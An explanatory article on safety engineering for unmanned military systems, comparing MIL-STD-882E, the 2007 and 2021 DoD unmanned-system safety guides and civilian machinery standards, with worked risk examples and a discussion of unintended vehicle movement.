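# Safety Engineering Standards for Unmanned Military Systems

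## What unmanned military systems are and how their safety is engineered

Unmanned military systems are vehicles and devices that armed forces use without an operator on board. They include aircraft, ground robots, boats, submersibles and some stationary equipment, such as sensors that soldiers leave in the field. Some carry weapons. A person may steer the machine by remote control or give it a mission that its software carries out. Safety engineering for these systems deals mostly with unintended harm, such as a ground robot crushing its mechanic or a drone dropping a bomb on its own runway.

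Two U.S. Department of Defense guides directly address the safety of unmanned military systems: the *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) and its update, the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). Both rest on a more general method that applies to any system the department buys, manned or unmanned. MIL-STD-882E (2012), the department's standard practice for system safety, sets out that method.

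### What counts as an unmanned system

The 2007 definition begins with an electro-mechanical system "able to exert its power to perform designed missions" and then adds three conditions.

The first is that no human operator is aboard. This concerns operators only, so a robotic ambulance full of wounded soldiers would still qualify.

The second condition covers manned systems that can run fully or partly in an autonomous mode. The text joins the conditions with "and", but a crewed vehicle has somebody aboard, which conflicts with the first condition. The sensible reading is that the second condition widens the first, so a helicopter that can fly with or without its pilot is included. Read literally, "partly" would also include any crewed aircraft with an autopilot, which is probably broader than intended.

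The third condition is that the designers intend the system to return, or at least to be recoverable. The Department of Defense's 2007 team named recoverability and the lack of an onboard operator as the two features that most affect how such a system operates. The team was concerned that a robot might come back contaminated from an unsurveyed area, damaged in battle, or with a hazardous device attached, and that a recovery crew would then have to walk up to it.

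The definition also covers both mobile and stationary systems. It includes the control station as well as the vehicle, so a frozen screen on the operator's console is a fault in the unmanned system. It explicitly includes unattended munitions and unattended ground sensors, but excludes artillery, missiles, rockets and their submunitions (the small bomblets a rocket scatters).

The 2007 glossary is not quite consistent with this. Its entries for unmanned aerial vehicles and unmanned ground vehicles, taken from other Pentagon documents, allow either to be "expendable or recoverable". An expendable drone is therefore an unmanned aerial vehicle but not an unmanned system, even though the guide lists unmanned aircraft as unmanned systems.

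The Department of Defense's 2021 glossary defines an unmanned system as one with the subsystems it needs to operate "partially or fully independent of human command and control", within specified constraints and in any domain. This definition drops the recoverability condition, the exclusion of missiles and the requirement that there be no operator. Read literally, it covers a missile that finds its own target but not a bomb-disposal robot that a soldier drives entirely by joystick, though probably neither result was intended.

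Three kinds of equipment show how much turns on the wording:

| System | 2007 definition | 2021 definition |
|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone, which flies into its target and explodes | Outside, because its designers never meant it to return | Inside, provided some of its functions run without the operator |
| Loitering munition, which circles until a target appears and then dives on it | Outside if it cannot land for reuse; arguable if it can | Inside |
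| Unattended ground sensor, which soldiers leave to watch or listen | Inside, by name | Inside |

Loitering munitions are difficult to classify. A model that can fly back and land when it finds no target meets the recoverability condition, but a reviewer could still exclude it as a missile. A reviewer who wanted to include even one-way models could point out that the 2007 list includes unattended munitions, which lie in wait and are also destroyed when they detonate.

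This was a minor problem in 2007, but it matters more now that armies use cheap expendable drones in very large numbers. A manager buying one-way drones could read the 2007 text and conclude that none of its guidance applied, even though such a drone can lose its radio link or take a command from the wrong sender, and its warhead sits in a crate beside soldiers long before launch. The drone would still undergo safety analysis under MIL-STD-882E, which covers every kind of defense system, but that analysis would leave out the guidance written specifically for unmanned systems.

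The 2021 guide has a better arrangement. Its twelfth design precept calls for safe recovery "if recovery is intended", while the seventeenth in the 2007 guide called for it without qualification. Whether a drone is meant to return now affects only that one precept, and the other thirty-five apply either way. A guide written today would do well to keep this arrangement and restore the 2007 guide's plain statement that no operator is aboard and its inclusion of the control station.

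### Hazard, mishap and risk

The Department of Defense defines the method's three main terms in MIL-STD-882E. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that unintentionally kills or injures people, causes occupational illness, damages or destroys equipment or other property, or harms the environment. Risk combines a mishap's severity and probability.

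The 2007 glossary uses an aircraft fire as an example. The fuel is a source of hazard, a leak and a spark are the causal factors that turn the hazard into a mishap, and the fire is the mishap. An engineer can remove the fuel, prevent the leak or keep sparks away, but some of these options are much more reliable than others.

The word "unintentionally" excludes the harm a weapon is meant to cause. It is a mishap when an armed drone kills a friendly soldier by mistake, but not when it kills an enemy soldier as its operators planned.

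### From finding a hazard to accepting it

The process in MIL-STD-882E has eight elements. First, the program manager (the official responsible for acquiring the system) and the contractor document how they will manage hazards, which requirements apply and who will have authority to accept risk. They also set up a hazard tracking system, a log of every hazard from discovery to acceptance. Next, they look for hazards in the hardware, software, human interfaces and intended environment, from development through disposal, using records of past mishaps where these exist.

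For each hazard they then assess the risk, list measures that might reduce it, and estimate the effect of each. They choose among the measures, build them in, and check by test, analysis, demonstration or inspection that they are in place and work. The designated authority must formally accept the remaining risk before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. If that risk is High or Serious, a representative of the future users must concur first. The eighth element continues for the life of the system. If experience in the field reveals a new hazard, or shows that a known one is worse than previously thought, the designated authority must decide again whether to accept the risk.

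Assessment starts with severity. A hazard takes the category of the worst result that it could credibly have:

| Category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
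| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness costing one or more work days | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness costing no work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Any one of the results in a row is enough to put a mishap in that category. The crash of a large drone in an empty desert can be Catastrophic because of the drone's price alone.

Probability has six levels. The mandatory part of the standard describes them in words, and an appendix offers numerical bands as an example. The next table puts both beside the risk level that the matrix assigns for each severity category:

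| Probability level | In the life of one item | Example band | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | Will occur several times | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
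| D Remote | Unlikely but possible | 1 in 1 million to under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that it may never be seen | Under 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | None | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Engineers combine a hazard's severity and probability into a code, so 1C means a Catastrophic mishap with Occasional probability. Two features of the matrix matter especially for armed systems. First, a hazard that could kill is always rated at least Medium risk, however rare the mishap, unless the designers remove the hazard. Second, the Remote band spans a factor of a thousand, while the Probable and Occasional bands each span a factor of ten, so a mishap can become much less likely without its code changing.

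Software needs a separate method, because past data give no reliable failure probability for a single software function.

### The order of preference, with an example

MIL-STD-882E ranks the ways of reducing risk from most to least effective, and a program should move down the list only when the option above is not feasible or does not do enough. Suppose that an electric ground robot has a single relay that feeds power to its tracks. If the relay welds itself shut, the robot can lurch forward while a mechanic is working on it. The five steps would look like this:

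1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material. The designers move the service points to a place that no moving part of the robot can reach.
2. Alter the design to make the mishap less severe or less probable. They put a second relay in series with the first, so that power flows only if both close.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the sequence. A switch cuts the drive power whenever somebody opens the service panel.
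4. Provide warning devices. A horn sounds whenever the tracks have power.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A placard tells the mechanic to disconnect the battery first.

For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on the fifth step alone. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot reduce a hazard to the Eliminated level, because the hazard is still present and only people's behaviour keeps it from causing harm.

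Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of the relay welding shut and the robot killing a mechanic is 5 in 1,000 over one robot's working life. Death makes the hazard Catastrophic and a probability of 5 in 1,000 is Occasional, so the code is 1C and the risk is High. The army should expect about five deaths in a fleet of 1,000 robots.

The designers add the second relay. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that it too has welded shut when the first one fails. If the two failures are independent, the probability of the mishap drops to 5 in 100,000. The mishap would be just as deadly, so the severity stays Catastrophic, but the probability is now Remote, which makes the code 1D and the risk Serious. To reach Medium, the designers would need to reduce the probability another fifty-fold. Until then, accepting the risk still requires the users' concurrence.

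That calculation holds only if the relays fail independently. If one relay failure in ten comes from something that hits both relays, such as a power surge or a bad production batch, the true figure is about 55 in 100,000, eleven times worse. Both the 2007 and 2021 guides ask designers to minimise such common-cause failures. Both figures fall in the same cell of the matrix, so it would not reveal the problem.

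The choice of exposure makes an even bigger difference. The appendix allows a program to count mishaps per item, per flight hour, per mile or per year. If each robot runs for 10,000 hours, the original 5 in 1,000 per lifetime becomes 5 in 10 million per hour. That rate is classed as Improbable, so the robot's risk rating falls from High to Medium even though the robot hasn't changed. The standard requires programs to document every numerical definition of probability they use. Readers of any risk assessment should probably check that definition before the colour of the cell.

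### Which edition is in force

As of December 2026, the current edition is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1. The department issued the E edition on 11 May 2012 and Change 1 on 27 September 2023. There is no public sign that it has issued MIL-STD-882F.

An F edition has been under discussion for some time. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, described a Pentagon group chartered in 2021 to recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a non-government one. The group found only one viable candidate among 31 possible replacements, from the engineering society SAE International, and rejected it in December 2022. Among other faults, it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before people were exposed to the hazard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that the group had listed gaps in the standard,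 and that the Air Force would prepare an F edition only if the group recommended it and the Defense Department's standardization council approved.

Later evidence all indicates that MIL-STD-882E is the current revision. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited it in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists its Change 1 as active and most current.

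Change 1 came out of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to cover features such as a way to render the weapon safe, a pre-planned abort after launch, and an adjustable explosive yield. The first two would matter a great deal on an expendable drone. The additions Hales quotes are more modest: a definition of civilian harm, a mention in the foreword, and civilian harm mitigation as another example of requirements a program should identify. Hales lists no change to the severity categories, the probability levels or the matrix.

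### The two guides and their precepts

MIL-STD-882E gives a program a way to handle hazards once they have been identified. The two guides help a program identify hazards by listing what tends to go wrong when nobody is aboard, and they also list what the program should aim for in response.

The 2007 guide began with a call from the Office of the Secretary of Defense to government, industry and academia. Specialists from the four armed services, NASA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, private companies and universities worked in six groups under a steering committee. When they compared their finished list with more than 115 existing policies, standards and similar documents, they found that twelve of their thirty points did not appear in any department-wide or service policy.

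The Pentagon offices responsible for research and engineering and for acquisition and sustainment produced the 2021 guide with a team of hardware, software and system safety experts from across the military departments. The guide is dated August 2021, but the Department of Defense released it publicly on 25 January 2022, when it published *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022). The guide's main additions concern autonomy and machine learning.

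Both guides consist chiefly of safety precepts. A precept is a general safety objective that steers management, operation or design without dictating a solution. The guides ask, for instance, that weapons be loaded and energised as late as possible in the operational sequence, and leave it to each program to work out how late that is. Precepts come in three kinds:

| Kind | What it guides | 2007 | 2021 |
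|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic | How the program office runs its safety work, such as assessing off-the-shelf parts | 6 | 9 |
| Operational | How people use the system, such as checking its state before starting a task | 5 | 12 |
| Design | What engineers build in, such as a way to abort and return to a safe state | 19 | 15 |
| Total | | 30 | 36 |

The operational row grew the most. Several of the new entries cover operators who share control with software. For example, the operator should know when autonomous behaviour is in use and be able to switch off a system's learning mode.

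The 2007 team also put an asterisk beside the 22 of the 30 precepts that apply to manned systems as well. The other eight apply only to unmanned systems. They include the rules that the machine should obey only valid commands from authorised sources, and that everyone should treat it as unsafe until somebody has verified that it is in a safe state.

The 2021 update changed the numbering of the precepts. Design precept 14, which in 2007 concerned what the system does when it loses its command link, concerns which targets an autonomous weapon may select in the 2021 version. A contract or safety report that cites a precept by number therefore needs to give the year as well.

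## Why general machinery safety rules are not enough

Factories and warehouses had safety rules for automated machines well before the Department of Defense wrote its 2007 guide for unmanned systems. The guide's reference list includes the American standards for industrial robots and driverless industrial vehicles, and its glossary takes several definitions from the robot standard. If those rules were enough for an armed ground robot, an army could use them with MIL-STD-882E, the general system safety standard, and would not need a separate guide.

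### What the general rules require

ISO 12100 is the basic safety standard for machinery. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition in 2010, and Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces its text. The designer first sets the machine's limits: its intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse, the space that it and the people around it need, and its working life. The designer then identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk from each, and reduces any risk that is too high.

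Designers reduce risk in three steps. They first change the design, for instance by slowing a moving part or widening a gap so that it cannot crush a hand. If that is not enough, they add guards and protective devices, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the machine when somebody comes close. Last, they provide instructions, warnings and advice on training. MIL-STD-882E uses nearly the same order, and a mechanic working on a ground robot would get much the same protection from either approach.

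The two standards differ more in what they count as harm. ISO 12100 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and leaves damage to property or the environment out of scope. The drone crash in an empty desert, which MIL-STD-882E can rate Catastrophic, therefore causes no harm under ISO 12100. This gap is easy to close because the same process can work equally well for other kinds of damage, according to a note in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition.

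ISO 12100 defines an emergency stop as a function, triggered by a single human action, that is intended to avert or reduce danger to people, the machine or the work in progress. ISO 13850 contains the detailed provisions. Under the draft edition, the stop command stays in effect until someone resets it where it was given, and resetting it allows the machine to be restarted but does not restart it.

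Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers the robot alone, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the cell where the robot works. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists cybersecurity among the 2025 additions, along with requirements for "collaborative" uses, in which people and robots share a workspace. ANSI B56.5 covers driverless industrial vehicles and the automated functions of manned ones, so it is the closest civilian counterpart to a standard for military ground robots.

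The draft of ISO 12100 has new provisions on remote control, remote software updates, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence whose behaviour changes in use. Public comment ends on 14 September 2026, according to *Safety of machinery* (2026), the entry for the draft from DIN, the German standards body.

### How European law treats military machines

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, turns many of the same ideas into law. It replaces a 2006 directive and appears to take effect on 20 January 2027, based on a timetable from the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions.

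The regulation does not apply to weapons, or to machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". Most aircraft and seagoing vessels fall outside it for other reasons. Part 1 of ISO's robot standard also excludes military uses, as well as underwater and airborne robots. A manufacturer therefore cannot show that an armed robot is safe by citing compliance with either text.

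These exclusions are weak evidence that the general rules are technically unsuitable for military machines. The regulation also excludes fairground rides and the machines that move performers above a stage, though the same physics applies to them. European lawmakers may have left defence equipment to national governments. An army could still choose to follow the general rules, so it matters whether they would be adequate.

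The word "specially" also leaves a borderline case. A commercial cart that an army buys and uses unchanged seems to stay within the regulation. If soldiers then bolt a machine gun to it, it presumably becomes a weapon and falls outside the regulation, and the original approval is of little help. The 2007 guide illustrates the danger of reuse with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Engineers had reused a software module from Ariane 4 that the new rocket did not need in flight, and the module failed when a number grew too large for the space allotted to it.

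### Six assumptions, tested on two machines

Safety rules for factory and warehouse machinery assume that dangerous energy is a by-product of the machine's work, that people can stay out of its reach, that somebody nearby will notice trouble, and that stopping is safe. They also assume that nobody is attacking the machine and that it still behaves as it did when it was approved. No standard lists these assumptions in this form, and some recent rules no longer rely on all of them.

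One kind of warehouse robot is a low driverless cart that carries shelves of goods to packers. An armed ground vehicle may have tracks and a machine gun, with an operator steering it by radio from several kilometres away.

The warehouse robot can hurt someone because it is heavy and it moves. Its designers can limit its speed and weight, and it will still deliver shelves. The armed vehicle's designers cannot limit a bullet's energy in the same way, because the bullet has to be able to injure people to be useful. They can only control when the gun has ammunition and power, and where it points. In some civilian machines, such as chainsaws, the dangerous part is also the part that does the work, but a chainsaw is never supposed to cut a person. A warehouse robot should always stop when somebody steps in front of it. The right response from the armed vehicle depends on who the person is, and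 ISO 12100 has no safeguard that makes that distinction.

The priorities differ as well. Under ISO 12100, designers put safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then ease of use, then cost. The 2007 guide's second programmatic precept calls for safety "consistent with mission requirements, cost and schedule".

Fences and other barriers keep people away from many factory machines. ISO 12100 also requires a design that lets the operator check, from the main control position, that nobody is in the danger zone. Where the operator cannot check and the machine cannot block its own start while someone is there, the European Union requires a warning sound or light and enough time for people to get clear. Warehouse robots already share aisles with packers, and newer rules provide for such shared spaces, but the warehouse's owner can still decide who enters and train them. An armed unmanned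 vehicle's danger zone moves with it and extends as far as its gun can fire. Farmers, children and enemy soldiers can all walk into that zone, and a warning before every burst of fire would give the intended targets time to get clear too.

The 2007 team pointed out that in manned systems, the human operator may be the last chance to prevent a mishap. Its example was a weapon on its way to a target that had stopped being hostile, a change that a person might have recognised. Neither of these machines has an operator aboard. In the warehouse, a packer can still hear a grinding wheel or smell an overheating battery and press the stop button, but the armed vehicle's operator has to rely on what the sensors send.

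ISO's draft includes rules for remote control that would be dangerous in battle. Where feasible, someone must give a command at the machine before remote control can begin. Once a person selects local control, the remote operator cannot override it. That makes sense in a warehouse, where the person beside the machine is most at risk. On a battlefield, that person may be an enemy soldier, who could select local control and keep the remote operator from taking it back.

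Stopping is the right response for the warehouse robot in nearly every emergency, and at worst the robot blocks an aisle. The draft requires a wirelessly controlled machine to stop automatically whenever it does not receive the correct signals. If the armed vehicle followed that rule, an enemy with a jammer could stop it wherever they chose, perhaps on a narrow road with a convoy behind it. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air. The civilian rules do allow for some exceptions. The Machinery Regulation waives the emergency stop where it would not reduce the risk, and the draft advises designers to question it where a quick stop creates new hazards. Designers must then decide what the machine should do instead, which is most of the problem for a military vehicle. The 2007 guide calls for a "pre-determined and expected state and mode" after the command link fails, which need not mean standing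 still.

The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 barely covers attackers. Its examples of misuse involve people who lose concentration, take the easiest way through a task or feel pressure to keep the machine running. The Machinery Regulation goes further and requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". In a warehouse, the third party might be a hacker or an angry former employee. The armed vehicle's attackers have jammers, explosives and time to take captured vehicles apart. Almost any attack is foreseeable in a war, so the phrase does not usefully limit what designers must defend against. The 2007 team listed jamming, capture and battle damage among its safety concerns, and wanted features to keep an enemy from reusing a captured vehicle.

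The gap is narrower for machines that change after approval. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that learns must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A warehouse robot can easily meet these requirements because it works in one building and its managers can update its software when the aisles are empty. The armed vehicle, however, gets a new task and a new area with every mission. The 2007 team also worried that new software sent to systems in the field, possibly over the internet, could fail because it loaded incompletely or did not match the hardware. Still, the European limit would be a reasonable place to start, since commanders already assign areas and tasks.

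The newest civilian rules have therefore relaxed most of these assumptions. They still depend on a site that somebody controls, with trained staff, a switch within reach and a time of day when nobody is around. Military machines spend much of their time on such sites, in depots and workshops, where general rules can be very useful. A separate guide has to cover the weapon everywhere and the vehicle once it leaves the site.

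### Nine kinds of mishap, later five

The 2007 team sorted hazards under nine "top-level mishaps". Each is an outcome with many possible causes, so a program can collect everything that might make a gun fire by accident, from a worn switch to a corrupted message, in one place. The table groups the nine by the kind of machine that can cause them and adds what became of each in the Department of Defense's 2021 guide:

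| 2007 top-level mishap | Machines that can cause it | 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Personnel injury | Any | Dropped |
| 6. Equipment damage | Any | Dropped |
| 7. Environmental damage | Any | Left to each service's policy and to legal guidance |
| 1. Unintended or abnormal mobility | Mobile | Widened to system operation or performance degradation |
| 8. Vehicle loss | Mobile | Dropped |
| 9. Vehicle collision | Mobile | Kept |
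| 2. Inadvertent firing or release of weapons | Armed | Kept |
| 3. Engaging or firing on unintended targets | Armed | Kept |
| 4. Damage to the system from its own weapons | Armed | Kept |

A crewed tank can cause all nine outcomes on the list, but unmanned systems need a separate guide because they can cause them in different ways. An unmanned vehicle could fire because a radio message arrived garbled, or drive off a bridge because a video picture froze, which would not happen with a crewed tank.

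The categories also overlap. If a ground robot runs over a soldier, the event is abnormal mobility, a collision and an injury, so analysts need a rule for choosing one category to avoid counting the same hazard three times. The guide also offers little help with ranking the categories. According to its main text, "top level" does not necessarily imply any particular importance, but according to its glossary, it does.

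The 2021 version cuts the list to five "example" mishaps, which it describes as neither complete nor in order of priority. The change from "mobility" to "operation" is an improvement, because an unattended sensor never moves and software can make a dangerous decision while a vehicle is parked. The 2007 list had no category for such failures until they hurt someone or broke something. The added words "performance degradation" are less suitable, because MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as involving actual harm. A camera that gradually loses focus has not harmed anyone yet, so it would fit better as a hazard.

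The cuts also leave out some hazards. Suppose a powerful radio transmitter on a parked drone burns a technician. The 2007 guide warned that designers might put strong transmitters, hydraulics or pneumatics in unmanned systems because they expected fewer people nearby. Under that guide, the burns would have counted as personnel injury. They fit none of the five examples in the 2021 guide, because the transmitter worked normally, nothing collided and no weapon fired. The 2021 guide also has no replacement for the 2007 design precepts on hazardous materials and exposure to equipment hazards.

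The omission was probably deliberate. The 2021 preface disclaims comprehensive advice on environmental and occupational health, and MIL-STD-882E already covers the technician. A shorter list also focuses attention where general rules are weakest. But a manager who treated the five examples as a full checklist would miss many ordinary accidents.

Each guide also has a list of safety concerns, longer than its list of mishaps, which changed in the same direction. It shrank from eighteen entries to thirteen, and the entries removed included enemy jamming, capture by the enemy and battle damage. The 2021 team then added four concerns about autonomy, including a system that carries out an order in an illegal or unethical way and a system that obeys an unauthorised party, such as an enemy operator. The second of these restores part of what had been cut.

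### What existing policy already covered

The 2007 project compared its thirty precepts with more than 115 existing documents and interviewed staff from the department and the services as part of the comparison. For each precept, the researchers recorded whether a document stated it, stated part of it, or only implied it through more general wording.

Twelve precepts were missing from both department-wide and service policy. Service policy partly covered nine others that department-wide policy did not cover at all. Both partly covered another four, and three more were fully covered in department-wide policy but only partly in service policy. Both fully covered only one precept, which requires a safety program consistent with MIL-STD-882. The comparison left out the remaining precept, on the information and control that safe operation requires.

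Combining these results with the asterisks that mark the 22 precepts shared with manned systems gives a picture that the guide does not draw:

| Coverage in existing policy | Precepts shared with manned systems | Precepts for unmanned systems only |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial at department level | 8 | 0 |
| Partial, in service policy only | 6 | 3 |
| None at either level | 8 | 4 |
| Not compared | 0 | 1 |
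| Total | 22 | 8 |

The right-hand column supports having a separate guide, since the study found none of the eight unmanned-only precepts in department-wide policy. The middle column weakens that case because eight of the twelve complete gaps concern precepts that apply equally to crewed weapons, including those on preventing uncommanded firing, providing a way to abort and limiting single points of failure. If the Pentagon really had no policy against uncommanded firing from crewed aircraft in 2007, its weapons policy in general was deficient, and a guide for unmanned systems was an odd way to fix that.

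More likely, the method made some of the gaps look wider than they were. The guide's reference list includes military standards for fuzes and for the ignition systems of rocket motors. Its glossary takes the definition of a safety feature, something that prevents unintentional arming or functioning, from the fuze standard. The services therefore had rules against weapons going off by accident, but they probably lacked a policy that set this goal for a complete weapon system rather than for one component.

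The team was also looking for matches to its own wording, and a broadly worded precept is easier to match than a narrow one. One of the twelve gaps was inevitable, because the fifth programmatic precept requires reviews of compliance with the precepts themselves, which no earlier policy could have required. The study compared only documents, so it cannot show how often engineers were already doing what the precepts require without a policy that made them do it.

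### New rules or old weapon rules

If 22 of the 30 precepts also apply to manned systems, perhaps an army could apply its existing weapon rules to unmanned systems instead of writing separate ones.

SAE International's *Considerations for Safe Store Operation on Manned and Unmanned Vehicles* (2017, first issued in 2012) takes nearly this approach ("stores" are weapons and other loads that an aircraft carries). It takes the principles for weapons on manned aircraft, which have worked for many years and which safety authorities in the United States and Europe have accepted, and applies them to unmanned vehicles. The guidelines come from aviation, but SAE considers the ideas equally valid on land and at sea. It does not offer them as a complete safety program.

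The 2021 guide gives the objection more support. The Pentagon considers the basic techniques of safety analysis to be the same for unmanned and manned systems. The 2007 version described autonomous unmanned systems as inherently hazardous to people and listed reasons such as unpredictable movements, loss of control and hardware or software failures. The 2021 revision of that sentence puts nearly the same list after the words "Manned and unmanned systems are hazardous to humans".

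The figure of 22 is too high, however, because at least two of the precepts with an asterisk don't fit manned systems as written, even though their general goals do. One specifies what should happen when the command link fails, but a pilot in the cockpit has no such link. Another requires two separate messages before a weapon fires and adds that they should not both come from the launching platform. In a crewed fighter they both do, because the pilot is on board.

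The eight precepts without an asterisk are more revealing because, apart from the one on compliance reviews, they cover things a crew would largely take care of without a written rule. A crew generally knows its mission and whether its gun is loaded. It recognises its commander, improvises when something breaks and tries to come home. Rules for manned weapons can therefore leave much of this out. Without a crew, designers have to assign each of these jobs to a sensor, software or a distant operator, and somebody has to check that it gets done. This is the best argument for a separate guide, regardless of how many precepts are new.

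Removing the crew also makes some safety decisions easier. With nobody aboard, a commander may choose to crash a failing drone in an empty field when a pilot would have tried to reach a runway. A guide that only added rules to those for manned systems would leave out such options.

The old rules, then, mostly hold for the weapon itself, but new rules are needed for whatever takes over the crew's work. The area that needs new rules has been growing. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Fornoff, 2018), an Army briefing on the revision of the 2007 guide, listed six "critical gaps" where no meaningful safety guidance or policy existed: inconsistent or missing definitions, control by authorised entities, autonomy that people can widen or narrow, autonomy that fails safely, the checking of autonomous functions, and artificial intelligence. None of these gaps is about a gun, a bomb or a fuze. The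 briefing gives no method for identifying the gaps, so it carries less weight than the 2007 study.

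## Unintended movement

The 2007 guide lists unintended or abnormal mobility first among its top-level mishaps but does not define it. A workable definition is movement at a place, speed or time that the people in charge of the vehicle did not want. This includes a parked robot that creeps forward and an aircraft that taxis along the correct route far too fast.

### Four kinds of unintended movement

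It helps to separate four kinds, because a measure that prevents one may do nothing about the others:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Motion without a command | A ground robot loses its radio link and keeps rolling down a slope |
| Motion that departs from the command | A steering sensor sticks, and a robot under orders to go straight veers off |
| Obedience to a valid but bad command | A robot drives off a cliff because its controller told it to |
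| A correct command carried out too late | A drone responds slowly to an order for a hard right turn and hits something |

The guides do not group their examples this way. The cliff and the late turn come from the Department of Defense's 2007 guide, and the rolling robot comes from its 2021 guide. The sticking sensor is a made-up example.

An order to drive off a cliff can be valid under the 2007 glossary, which defines a valid command as one that comes from an authorised source, arrives exactly as sent and is something the vehicle can execute. The guide also calls for the system to challenge commands that exceed its capabilities or violate safety protocol. Challenging such a command seems better than refusing it, since a commander may occasionally have a good reason to destroy the vehicle.

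Under the 2021 guide, the system should reject an invalid command, report it and fall back on a preset action. But the guide defines a valid command as anything the system is "allowed or capable to perform" in its current mode, so a command to drive off a cliff would be valid if the robot could carry it out. A note in brackets says that a system cannot violate predefined rules, so the intended word was probably "allowed".

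The 2007 guide describes a real accident similar to the cliff example. A drone had just landed safely, then accelerated along the runway because its mission plan set a taxi speed of 130 knots (about 240 km/h) for the next waypoint, a programmed position on its route. The operator did not know about this setting. The drone could not make the turn at the waypoint, ran off the runway and was extensively damaged. The guide does not identify the aircraft or give the date.

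The guide gives the causes as the automated generation of mission plans and the operator's inability to interpret them. Blaming the operator is a little unfair, because the plan was in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation programmers use, and came with no overview or trend data. Hardly anyone could have spotted the error in that form. The aircraft worked as designed, so better brakes or a better radio would not have removed either cause.

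Operators can find it hard to tell a delayed command from a steering fault, because in both cases they move the stick and the vehicle does not turn. If the command was only delayed and the operator pushes harder, both commands eventually arrive and the vehicle turns too far. The 2007 guide suggests that designers consider a time limit after which safety-critical commands expire. That makes sense for turns, but a stop command to a ground robot should probably never expire, because stopping late is usually better than not stopping.

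### Keeping a vehicle still

Both guides call for propulsion to be off when a system powers up. The 2007 guide's fourth design precept also calls for isolating power from both weapons and propulsion until as late in the operation as practical. Isolation is a stronger safeguard than not sending a start command, because a software error that sends the command cannot close a switch that somebody has opened by hand.

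The 2021 version of that precept no longer mentions propulsion. Propulsion still appears in an example under the seventh design precept, which says that it should be off at power-up and in safe states. Taken literally, this would require a drone's engine to switch off in mid-air whenever the drone entered a safe state. That rule makes sense for a vehicle on the ground, but the older wording, "as late in the operational sequence as practical", is better for everything else.

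Turning off the motor does not hold a vehicle on a hill, as the rolling robot shows. A spring-applied brake that needs electrical power to release would hold it even after a total power failure. The next section covers what the rest of the system should do when the link fails.

Both guides say that starting or restarting a system should not produce motion that could harm operators or servicing crews. They also say that a system may need its last known state to recover from an unintended shutdown. These recommendations can conflict. Suppose a robot's computer crashes while the robot is driving at 5 m/s, and a mechanic restarts it. If the software restores everything it was doing, the robot drives into the mechanic. It should recover its position, faults and mission, then wait for a new command before moving. An aircraft whose computer restarts in flight must resume flying without waiting for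 a command, so the software must also be able to tell whether the aircraft is airborne.

### Limits on speed, place and manoeuvre

Designers can limit what software may do with a moving vehicle. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide recommends limiting, as appropriate to the risk, how long an autonomous function that affects safety runs, where it may operate and how much it may influence the vehicle's motion. An automatic check should enforce these limits where a person cannot approve or supervise the function.

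A check of this kind would have been an easy way to prevent the runway accident. The software could have rejected any taxi speed above 30 knots by comparing two numbers, without analyzing the rest of the plan. The sideways force needed for a turn of a given radius rises with the square of the speed, so a turn at 130 knots takes about 42 times as much force as the same turn at 20.

Rollovers are harder to prevent with a single speed limit, because the safe speed depends on the slope and the sharpness of the turn. In the 2021 guide's example, separate software on a different processor checks whether a ground vehicle would remain stable on each path its navigation software proposes. The check should still work if the navigation software crashes or produces strange output, unless both rely on the same faulty tilt sensor.

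A speed limit that is sensible in a depot could leave a vehicle exposed on a road under fire, so a commander may need to raise it. Letting the commander choose among limits that engineers have already tested would be safer than letting anyone switch the check off.

An area limit can keep a vehicle away from a mapped cliff, but not from a new bomb crater that has not been mapped. The 2007 glossary calls ditches, craters and similar drops "negative obstacles". A sensor that detects only objects sticking up from the ground will miss them.

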